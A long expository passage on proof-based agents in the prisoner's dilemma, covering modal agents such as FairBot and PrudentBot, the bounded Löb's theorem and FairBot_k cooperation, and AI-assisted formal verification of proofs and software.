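When PrudentBot plays FairBot, PrudentBot's second condition requires ¬□⊥ → ¬[FB(DB)] to be provable. This sentence is true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and at later worlds because FairBot defects against DefectBot there, so the condition holds everywhere. PrudentBot's formula therefore reduces to [PB(FB)] ↔ □[FB(PB)], and FairBot's is [FB(PB)] ↔ □[PB(FB)]. As in the match between two FairBots, [PB(FB)] and [FB(PB)] are true at world 0 and stay true, so both agents cooperate.

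When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, its first condition holds at every world, since CooperateBot always cooperates. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so ¬□⊥ → ¬[CB(DB)] is false from world 1 on, where ¬□⊥ is true. Its boxed form is still true at world 1, because the only earlier world is 0, where the implication holds, but it is false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects, and proving this requires PA+2.

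The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1 for its second condition. With PA, that condition would be □¬[X(DB)]. Against FairBot, ¬[FB(DB)] is false at world 0, so the condition would be false from world 1 on and PrudentBot would defect. It would also defect against itself, because its choice against DefectBot has the same values as FairBot's.

A PrudentBot can use other theories for its two conditions, but some choices prevent two PrudentBots from cooperating. In the online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, a coauthor explains that two PrudentBots cooperate only if each one's second theory can prove the consistency of the other's first theory. An ordinary PrudentBot, which uses PA and PA+1, therefore does not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. The second agent "cooperates" with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, so PA+1 is too weak to prove that this agent defects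 against DefectBot. In a reply, a commenter recommends using PA for the first condition and PA+N, with a large N, for the second, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable.

The chain can also show that two definitions describe the same agent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presents a "Payorian" FairBot, based on an idea of Andrew Critch's, with the formula x ↔ □(□x → y), where x means that the agent cooperates and y means that its opponent does. The agent cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof of x. According to the tutorial, cooperation is easier to prove between two of these agents than between two ordinary FairBots, but the Payorian and ordinary versions make the same choices. As long as y stays true along the chain, x stays true. At the first world where y is false, □x is still true, so □x → y is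 false and x is false at every later world. FairBot's formula, □y, has the same values at every world.

### How far along the chain to look

The chain is infinite, but we only need to calculate a finite part of it, because a sentence □φ can change its value at most once. It starts out true, and if φ is false at some world, □φ is false at every world after that. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact as a lemma.

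The number of worlds we need to check for a closed formula depends on its modal depth, the largest number of boxes nested inside one another. A formula of depth d has the same value at world d and all later worlds. A formula of depth 0 has no boxes, so its value is the same at every world. Suppose φ has depth d − 1 and keeps its value from world d − 1 on. If φ is false at any world up to d − 1, then □φ is false from world d on. If φ is true at all of those worlds, then φ and □φ are true at every world. A formula built with connectives can change value only at a world where one of its parts does. For example, FairBot's choice against DefectBot is □⊥, which has depth 1 and settles at world 1. PrudentBot's choice against CooperateBot simplifies to □□⊥, which has depth 2 and settles at world 2.

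If we calculate the matches directly from the agents' formulas, without finding the fixed points, we can stop once no boxed sentence changes between two neighboring worlds. The values at one world determine the values of all the boxed sentences at the next, so none will change after that. Each boxed sentence can change only once, so the calculation ends after at most as many steps as there are boxed sentences. The number of matches among the two agents and all the third parties they consider is at most the square of the number of agents. The whole calculation therefore takes time polynomial in the total length of the agents' formulas.

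*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the agents themselves as "computationally intractable", but reports that a Haskell program efficiently calculates what they do. The program also helped the researchers design agents. According to the announcement of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, an earlier agent, Masquerade, had most of the properties the researchers wanted but did not cooperate with FairBot. They found nothing better until they had a program to evaluate matches.

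### The complexity of GL

Deciding whether GL proves a formula is much harder when the formula contains letters. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, and that every other problem with this property can be translated into it. Many complexity theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems require more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

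Bou and Joosten report that the problem is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single letter, but takes only polynomial time for closed formulas, which have no letters. Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, credits the polynomial-time result to Chagrov and Rybakov. In K, the basic logic that GL extends, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for closed formulas. GL is easier because the value of a closed formula at a world depends only on how long a chain of worlds comes before it, so a single chain represents every case. This fails for formulas with letters, because a letter can be true at one world and false at another with an equally long chain before it.

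A match between two specified modal agents involves only closed formulas, so it is one of the easy cases. Questions about an unspecified opponent need letters. For example, to check whether two formulas lead to the same choice whatever the opponent does, we would represent the opponent's behavior with a letter. In the worst case, this check is as hard as deciding GL formulas in general.

### Why there is no best modal agent

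Matches are easy to calculate, which raises the question of whether PrudentBot is the best possible modal agent. Barasz and colleagues could not find a useful definition of "best" that any agent satisfies, and several of their results show why.

The choice of a rank 0 agent depends only on how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that such an agent, X, cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because PA can prove that the first proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. PA then proves that X's opponent cooperates in both matches, so X must make the same choice in both. To cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot, an agent therefore needs some test like PrudentBot's, which uses DefectBot as a third party.

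No agent can do best against every opponent, because an opponent may reward or punish any feature of an agent. For any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot.

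Even if we dismiss TrollBot as perverse and ignore opponents that punish an agent for its choices elsewhere, no modal agent can make the best choice in every match. JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, shows why. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, because JustBot cooperates with the program and the program defects. A modal agent can't do this because it responds only to its opponent's behavior, and FairBot and JustBot make the same choice against every opponent.

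The remaining obstacle is that every modal agent's choices settle at some finite point on the chain. WaitFairBot_K takes advantage of this:

[WFB_K(X)] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB_K)])

The first condition makes WaitFairBot_K defect at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. Suppose X's choice against DefectBot has settled on defection by world K. At world K, X's choice can't yet depend on any difference between WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot, so X defects against WaitFairBot_K too. The second condition is therefore false at every later world, and both agents continue to defect.

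A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) instead of PA could have cooperated with WaitFairBot_K. It "cooperates" with every opponent up to world K+1, which is long enough to satisfy WaitFairBot_K, and from then on each has a reason to cooperate with the other. This FairBot still defects against DefectBot. But it fails to cooperate with a WaitFairBot that has a larger K, so no single modal agent that defects against DefectBot can cooperate with WaitFairBot_K for every K.

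Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough against opponents that someone might actually write, since TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they do not have a formal version of this argument. They also suggest allowing agents to use quantifiers, so that an agent could check, for example, whether any agent can exploit its opponent. This might remove the obstacles above, but it could also make the outcomes uncomputable again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that GL becomes undecidable if we allow quantifiers over sentences. With quantifiers over numbers, the set of formulas that are always provable in PA is Π₂-complete, so a program cannot even list them.

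The same limits appear in other games, such as matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match; otherwise the second wins. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that this game has no equilibrium if the players submit modal agents, even if they choose their agents at random. Any random choice puts almost all of its probability on some finite set of agents. Against an opponent that always responds to their previous move, all of these agents stop changing their choices by some world N. The other player can therefore beat every agent in the set by submitting one that makes the winning response to the opponent's choice at the previous world, and stops changing its own choice after N. The post restores an equilibrium by letting the agents themselves randomize.

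Interest in modal agents has declined since 2014, partly because of these results. In a closing comment on *Modal Combat*, one commenter doubts that any "deeply useful form of optimality" exists for them. The commenter now sees them as a way to illustrate basic ideas in decision theory and prefers to study decisions with logical inductors.

### What the calculation assumes

The method works only if both players are modal agents. CliqueBot is not one, because it treats two programs with identical behavior differently if their source code differs. A program that simulates its opponent, or cooperates if some unrelated calculation stops, may not be a modal agent either. FairBot still has a well-defined choice against such a program, but the chain of worlds gives no general way to find it.

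The method also relies on PA being sound, or at least on PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on all being consistent. The consistency of the first theory alone is not enough. Let T be PA with the false extra axiom that PA is inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves its own inconsistency, so adding the axiom "T is consistent" produces a contradiction. A PrudentBot that used T in place of PA would check its second condition in this contradictory theory, which proves everything, including that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would therefore cooperate with CooperateBot, which is its value at world 1 in the table, although the value that persists is defection.

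The proofs that □ refers to may have any length. If we limit the agents to proofs of at most k symbols, the laws of GL no longer hold in the same form. For example, A → B and A may each have a proof within the limit while the shortest proof of B is longer than k symbols. We can therefore use the chain to compute what the unlimited agents do, but we need a separate argument to show that limited versions do the same.

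The program that fills in the table gives an outside analyst the answer, but it is not one of the players, so it does not end FairBot's own search against DefectBot. We could use the chain to build a different kind of agent that does stop. A reply in the online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues describes a program that first checks whether its opponent has the same standard format, with a modal formula plugged in. If so, it calculates the outcome from the two formulas. A tournament organizer could also accept formulas instead of programs and do the calculation for everyone. Unlike two CliqueBots, these players would not need identical strategies to cooperate. But they would have to agree on a format in advance, and they could not use the shortcut against an opponent written any other way.

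## Limiting the length of the proofs an agent may search

The chain of worlds shows what the unlimited agents do, but not what FairBot_k does, since it searches only proofs of at most k symbols. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length, and used it to show that two FairBot_k agents cooperate if k is large enough. Nobody has calculated how large k has to be.

### What changes with a budget

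When FairBot_k plays an opponent X, it goes through every string of at most k symbols and checks whether the string is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot_k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this program DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". A more efficient search would lead to the same choice, because the choice depends only on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists.

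If the theory proves only truths, FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, whatever the length limit k. Against DefectBot, it searches its whole list, finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and defects. Other behavior depends on k. For example, FairBot_10 defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits into ten symbols. Critch and colleagues consider a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, more than enough to prove a similar fact about DefectBot.

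FairBot_k's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to predict. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% predicted that both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Most of them expected an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Löb's theorem resolves this problem for agents with no limit on proof length, but it does not guarantee that the proof fits into k symbols. Raising k does not obviously help, because it also changes the sentence to be proved. For example, FairBot_1000 needs a proof about FairBot_1000, which performs a much longer search than FairBot_100.

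The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, and using each one takes additional symbols. Critch writes e(ℓ) for the number of symbols it may take to prove, inside the theory, that a given proof of ℓ symbols is correct.

| Any length | Limited length |
|---|---|
| If φ has a proof, so does □φ. | If φ has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, □_ℓ φ has one of at most e(ℓ) symbols. |
| □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+c} ψ), where c is the cost of the extra line |
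| □φ → □□φ | □_ℓ φ → □_{e(ℓ)} □_ℓ φ |

The numbers on the right only increase, so an argument that uses these facts several times could start with a proof within the length limit and end with one that exceeds it.

### The bounded version of Löb's theorem

Let T be PA or a theory that extends it, and let p[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Let f be a computable function that sets the limit on proof length for each k. By Critch's theorem, if f grows fast enough and T proves that □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for every k above some number k₁, then there is a threshold k₂ such that T proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

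A single proof, of some fixed length N, covers every k above k₂. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing k into it, which takes about log k symbols. The length of the proof therefore grows much more slowly than the budget, which is why a larger budget eventually helps.

Critch's theorem needs four assumptions about T:

- T can express every computable function, as PA can.
- T can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. If T used k tally marks instead, any sentence about FairBot_k would be longer than k symbols, and FairBot_k could never find a proof of it.
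- T allows abbreviations, so that a proof need not repeat a long formula in full.
- T can check its own proofs at a cost of at most e(ℓ). Critch and colleagues assume that this cost is linear, so that checking a proof twice as long takes about twice as many symbols.

How fast f has to grow depends on how much work it takes to check a proof. If that work grows linearly with the proof's length, f(k) must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of log k. The definition Critch and colleagues print requires this for only one multiple, which is too weak. With f(k) = ½ log₂ k, any sentence that contains k in binary is too long to have a proof within the limit f(k). The premise □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] would then hold trivially, even if p[k] were "k is not equal to k".

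The proof follows that of Löb's theorem in the first section, but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a second, smaller length bound g(k), which must grow faster than log k but slowly enough that e(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If f(k) = k and checking is linear, g(k) = √k works. The diagonal lemma then gives a formula ψ[k] such that T proves ψ[k] ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k]). The following steps take place inside T, for large k.

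1. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Replacing ψ[k] by its definition takes roughly log k more symbols and gives a proof of □_{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k].
2. By the assumption about checking, □_{g(k)} ψ[k] has a proof of at most e(g(k)) symbols.
3. Together, these give a proof of p[k] with roughly g(k) + e(g(k)) + log k symbols. For large k this is less than f(k), so □_{g(k)} ψ[k] → □_{f(k)} p[k].
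4. The premise of the theorem gives □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k], so □_{g(k)} ψ[k] → p[k]. That is the right-hand side of the definition of ψ[k], so T proves ψ[k] for all large k.
5. The proof of this general statement has a fixed length N, so for each particular k there is a proof of ψ[k] with roughly N + log k symbols. For large k this is less than g(k). T can verify this too, so it proves □_{g(k)} ψ[k], and by step 4 it proves p[k].

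### A gap in the published theorem

Step 3 compares the length of a proof with f(k). Because this step takes place inside T, f(k) must be large enough and T must prove that it is.

A contrived budget function shows the difference. Let f(k) = k unless some proof of a contradiction in T has at most k symbols, in which case f(k) is the length of the shortest such proof. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k, but T cannot prove this. Now let p[k] be "every proof of a contradiction in T has more symbols than k has binary digits". T can prove the theorem's premise, because if p[k] were false, f(k) would be at most the number of binary digits in k, and p[k], which contains all those digits, would be too long to have a proof within the budget. But the theorem's conclusion would amount to a proof in T of T's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The theorem therefore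 fails for this f, even though f does grow fast enough.

This is probably what was wrong with the proof in the journal paper *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Levine reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the proof in July 2026, while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. Levine does not describe the gap, but he asks anyone applying the theorem to a specific theory to establish the "internal domination" it requires, and then to use the "repaired cooperation argument". Both phrases fit a hypothesis that now requires T to prove that f outgrows the costs.

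The correction makes little difference to FairBot_k because its budget function is f(k) = k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any given polynomial in log k. The remaining step is to show that T can prove a suitable bound on the resources needed for checking.

### Two FairBot_k cooperate

Let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p[k] true. T can prove this from the source code, so T proves □_k p[k] → p[k] for every k. By the bounded theorem with f(k) = k, T proves p[k] for every k above some threshold. If T proves only truths, the two programs cooperate for those k, which means each found a proof of at most k symbols.

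The two programs can cooperate even if their source code differs. Let A_k and B_k be FairBot_k written in two different languages, and let p[k] be "A_k and B_k cooperate with each other". A proof of p[k] can be extended by a few lines to prove that each program cooperates with the other. We can reserve half of the length limit for those lines and apply the theorem with f(k) = k/2.

Critch also proves that FairBot_k cooperates with a wider class of opponents, roughly those that cooperate whenever they can easily verify that the other player cooperates. But if an opponent's code is so complicated that no short proof of its cooperation exists, FairBot_k defects even if the opponent would have cooperated.

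The argument also works for agents that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe an agent that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. When k is large and q is at least 0.5, each of two such agents defects with probability at most 1 − q, so both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.98 when q = 0.99.

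The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. CupodBot_k, for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", defects if it proves within k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. It seems kinder than FairBot_k because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. But if a short proof exists that CupodBot_k defects against its copy, CupodBot_k finds it and defects. By the same theorem, two copies of CupodBot_k defect against each other for large k. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that a human institution about to reveal its inner workings should first consider changing from a policy like CupodBot's to one like FairBot's. The analogy is loose, since institutions rarely have rules precise enough to prove theorems about.

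### A theory that meets the assumptions

Critch's theorem applies to any theory with the right properties, but someone still has to show that a particular theory has them. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues did this for a theory they call S. It adds two constants to PA, c_C and c_D, which stand for the actions, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

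S can express every computable function because it contains PA. It uses binary numerals, and the argument uses no abbreviations. Instead of assuming that the work of checking grows linearly, Duclaux and colleagues prove that it is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16. They checked the whole argument with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. According to Levine, an earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered only a specially designed system of proof rules.

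The theorem still holds when f(k) = k, even though a polynomial of degree 16 grows much faster than a linear function, because the argument only requires checking short proofs. We can no longer use √k as the smaller budget, because its sixteenth power is k⁸, which grows faster than k. But we can use (log k)², whose sixteenth power, (log k)³², is eventually much smaller than k.

### FairBot_k against CupodBot_k

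Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot_k defects against CupodBot_k while CupodBot_k cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs look the same except that C and D are exchanged. This suggests that they take opposite actions but does not prove it, because C and D need not play the same role in the theory that the programs use. If the theory represents C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about C and the corresponding proof about D may have different lengths, and only one of them may fit into k symbols.

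S treats the two constants in exactly the same way, so Duclaux and colleagues can make the argument from symmetry precise.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. The axioms of PA do not contain these constants, and S includes the action axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a proof of the exchanged sentence, with the same number of symbols.
2. Exchange C and D throughout FairBot_k's source code, including in the sentence it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot_k. The same exchange turns CupodBot_k into FairBot_k.
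3. When the two programs play each other, the sentence that one tries to prove is therefore the mirror image of the other's. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot_k would cooperate and CupodBot_k would defect. This is impossible, because S proves only truths and FairBot_k never cooperates with an opponent that defects. So both searches fail, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates.

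Step 3 requires some care because a sentence about a program usually refers to it by a code number, and exchanging c_C and c_D would leave that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains the two constants, so the exchange turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CupodBot_k.

The outcome is (D, C) for every k. The chain of worlds gives the same outcome for the unlimited versions of the two agents. But the proof relies on the exact symmetry of S, so it does not establish the outcome for a theory that treats C and D differently.

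### An agent that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues also found an error in one of the published examples. DIMCID_k defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. Critch and colleagues present its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise with the answer (C, C). In fact, DIMCID_k defects against every program, including CooperateBot, if k is large enough.

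Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID_k defects. Then the sentence "if DIMCID_k cooperates, then its opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is provably false. DIMCID_k finds that proof and defects. A short proof that DIMCID_k defects would therefore make it defect, so by the bounded theorem it does defect. The argument does not depend on the opponent's behavior. The UDT agent's first rule guards against the same kind of self-fulfilling proof in Newcomb's problem.

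This also settles what FairBot_k does against DIMCID_k, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Since DIMCID_k defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot_k defects as well.

The same kind of conditional is harmless in CIMCIC_k, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Two of these agents cooperate with each other for large k, by the bounded theorem, because a short proof that both cooperate would give each of them a short proof of its conditional. CIMCIC_k also cannot be exploited. If it cooperates, the conditional it proved is true, so its opponent cooperates too.

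### Proving that a search has failed

If FairBot_k finds a proof, S can usually give a short proof that the search succeeded by presenting what FairBot_k found. If the search fails, S can still prove that it failed, since there are only finitely many strings to rule out, but that proof may need more than k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot_k, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot_k defects against its copy. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. If there were such a proof, AntiBot_k would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails and AntiBot_k defects. The sentence "AntiBot_k defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols.

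A longer proof could go through all the strings one by one, but their number grows exponentially with k. Shorter proofs may exist, but nobody knows how short they can be in general.

The length limit matters when an agent's choice depends on another agent's search failing. CupodTrollBot_k searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot_k's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. FairBot_k's code is different, so CupodTrollBot_k finds no proof and cooperates with it. But FairBot_k cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot_k's search through proofs of up to k symbols fails.

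Whether FairBot_k can find the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot_k is an open problem. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each n by a finite check, and results by Friedman and Pudlák show that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if FairBot_k finds its proof, then S proves Con(n) in about n symbols, for an n only slightly smaller than k. In their calculations they assume that FairBot_k's proof does not fit within its length limit, but they call this a convention and repeat the calculations with the opposite assumption.

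PrudentBot has the same difficulty. The limited version, PrudentBot_k, cooperates if it proves within k symbols both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Like the unlimited version, it exploits CooperateBot. But FairBot_k defects against DefectBot only because its search fails, so PrudentBot_k must prove that failure to cooperate with FairBot_k. If the proof fits into k symbols, the two cooperate, and otherwise they both defect. The same is true of two copies of PrudentBot_k. It is therefore not known whether PrudentBot_k keeps the unlimited version's advantage over FairBot.

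The unlimited PrudentBot avoids the problem by using the stronger theory PA+1 for its second condition. The natural counterpart for a bounded PrudentBot is a higher limit on proof length for that condition, high enough to include a proof of failure. With known methods, however, that limit might have to be vastly larger than k.

### The missing threshold

The outcomes known so far depend on the budget in different ways.

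| Match | Outcome | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot_k and DefectBot | (D, D) | Every k |
| FairBot_k and CupodBot_k, in S | (D, C) | Every k |
| FairBot_k and CooperateBot | (C, C) | Every k above an unknown threshold |
| FairBot_k and its copy | (C, C) | Every k above an unknown threshold |
| CupodBot_k and its copy | (D, D) | Every k above an unknown threshold |
| FairBot_k and CupodTrollBot_k | (D, C) or (C, C) | Depends on the lengths of proofs that searches fail |
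| PrudentBot_k and FairBot_k | (D, D) or (C, C) | Depends on the lengths of proofs that searches fail |

When an outcome holds for every k, it does so because S proves only truths, which rules out a proof of any length. Showing that a search succeeds requires a proof that is short enough. Duclaux and colleagues often establish that a proof exists by using Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which a theory proves every sentence that is true in all of its models. The theorem does not limit the proof's length, so they show that a threshold exists without calculating it.

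The threshold is computable. S has a proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every k above some number, so a program that lists the proofs of S will eventually find such a proof and can read the number from it. But this may take far too long to be useful.

A rough calculation suggests that the known argument requires a very large k. Suppose that checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes exactly ℓ¹⁶ symbols, and that the argument only needs to check a proof of log₂ k symbols. The check then fits into k symbols only if k is more than about 3 × 10³². The true threshold depends on the shortest proof that the programs cooperate and could be far lower. Still, a proof of cooperation "for large k" could apply only to budgets larger than any computer will ever search.

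One of Levine's open problems for mathematicians is to find an explicit threshold. The general problem is to determine how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard theory, would make it possible to calculate a sufficient budget in advance. A more specific problem is to find a number such that two FairBot_k cooperate in a particular theory whenever k is above it. For the theory S, there is now a proved bound on the resources needed for checking, but the number itself is still unknown.

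Critch and colleagues ask for a version of GL that records how long each proof has to be. The program that calculates matches between modal agents could then also report the proof-length limit each agent needs. Levine suggests starting much smaller: choose a weak theory and two specific agents, run the search, and record the smallest limit k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for other pairs would show how quickly k grows as the agents' code gets longer.

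## Finding the proofs in practice

Even if a proof of cooperation fits within an agent's budget, the agent still has to find it. FairBot_k's definition suggests trying every string of at most k symbols. There are about 10^130 strings of length 100 in an alphabet of 20 symbols, and about 10^170 in an alphabet of 50. With 50 symbols, a machine that had checked 10^18 strings per second since the Big Bang would still be on strings of length 21, and a machine 50 times as fast would be on strings of length 22.

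A program can avoid much of this waste by generating only correct proof steps instead of arbitrary strings. But there are usually many possible next steps, and with ten choices at each point, there would be 10^50 proofs of 50 steps.

A successful search can take much less computation than a failed one. A program that tries shorter strings first finds a proof of ℓ symbols after roughly 50^ℓ attempts at most, however large k is. To rule out a proof of up to k symbols, it must try about 50^k strings. FairBot_k therefore searches longest against opponents like DefectBot, although anyone who reads DefectBot's code can see that it always defects. A designer who trusts PA could have FairBot_k run the opponent for a while first and skip the search if it defects, because PA cannot then prove that it cooperates. This shortcut does not help if the opponent's own choice depends on a long search.

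### Gödel's question about short proofs

Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could avoid exponential search. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) traces the question to a 1956 letter from Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude". Mathematicians could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, they would have no reason to think further about the problem.

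Gödel's question is closely related to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. Solving Sudoku puzzles of arbitrary size is an example of an NP problem. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would therefore show that P = NP.

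As Aaronson explains, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete if we write k in unary, as a row of k marks. The input is then at least as long as the proofs we are looking for, so a program can check a proposed proof in time polynomial in the length of the input, which puts the problem in NP.

We can show that it is also as hard as any problem in NP by translating satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem, into it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

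1. Take a formula F with variables x₁ to xₘ. Replace each variable xᵢ with the equation xᵢ = 0, and write the arithmetical sentence "there are numbers x₁ to xₘ such that F".
2. If some choice makes F true, PA can prove the sentence by naming suitable numbers and evaluating F piece by piece. The length of this proof is at most some polynomial in the length of F. Let k be that bound.
3. If no choice makes F true, the sentence is false, and PA has no proof of it if PA proves only truths.
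4. So F is satisfiable exactly when the sentence has a proof of at most k symbols.

If we write k in binary instead, no polynomial-time method exists. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits, so the proof can be exponentially longer than the input. Consider any computation that takes up to 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n. We can write a short sentence stating that it answers "yes". If the sentence is true, a record of the run gives a proof, and we can write the length of that proof in binary with only a few times n digits. A polynomial-time method would therefore let us find the answer to every such computation in polynomial time, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. Unary is the more useful measure for proof-based agents, since an agent that searches for proofs of up to k symbols must at least be able to read a proof that long.

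A fast general method for finding short proofs would therefore settle P versus NP, which was still open in December 2026. Aaronson reported in 2011 that essentially all complexity theorists assume P and NP are different. If they are right, every polynomial-time method fails on some sentences, but those may not be the sentences an agent needs to prove. For example, anyone with the general proof that two FairBot_k agents cooperate for large k could adapt it to a particular k almost immediately.

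### Proofs that people want

Theorems that interest people often have proofs with a structure that makes them easier to find. In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to translate known mathematics into a form a computer could check, but a blind search would still never have found such a proof.

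Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way, with an average of about 440 lines each. Intermediate theorems greatly shorten the search for a proof, as a rough calculation shows. A blind search for a proof of 1,000 symbols may have to try 50^1000 strings. If someone supplies ten suitable intermediate statements, each with a proof of 100 symbols, ten searches of 50^100 strings are enough. This is still far too many, but we can divide each part again until the remaining searches are short. The hard part is then choosing good intermediate statements, which mathematicians and language models can often do.

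A language model can help find proofs even if it makes many mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. The checker is a small program, so it is much easier to trust than the model.

Proofs about software used to require years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code.

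In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026) mentions a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

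The comparison with seL4 shows how much less effort proofs about programs now take, but the proofs about the libraries establish a much weaker property. They show that certain programs do not crash, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires.

### What a proof about a program covers

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding large numbers of automatically generated inputs to small test programs, each of which passes its input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test programs and show that each one exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

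The proofs do not show that the libraries give correct results. A compression library that silently returned the wrong file could still satisfy them. The proofs also do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the test programs never use. They are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, so they apply to a real computer only if it behaves like the model.

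Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program, which the security companies Zellic and V12 believe to be the first of its kind. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects verify compiled code rather than source code, so their results hold even if the compiler has bugs.

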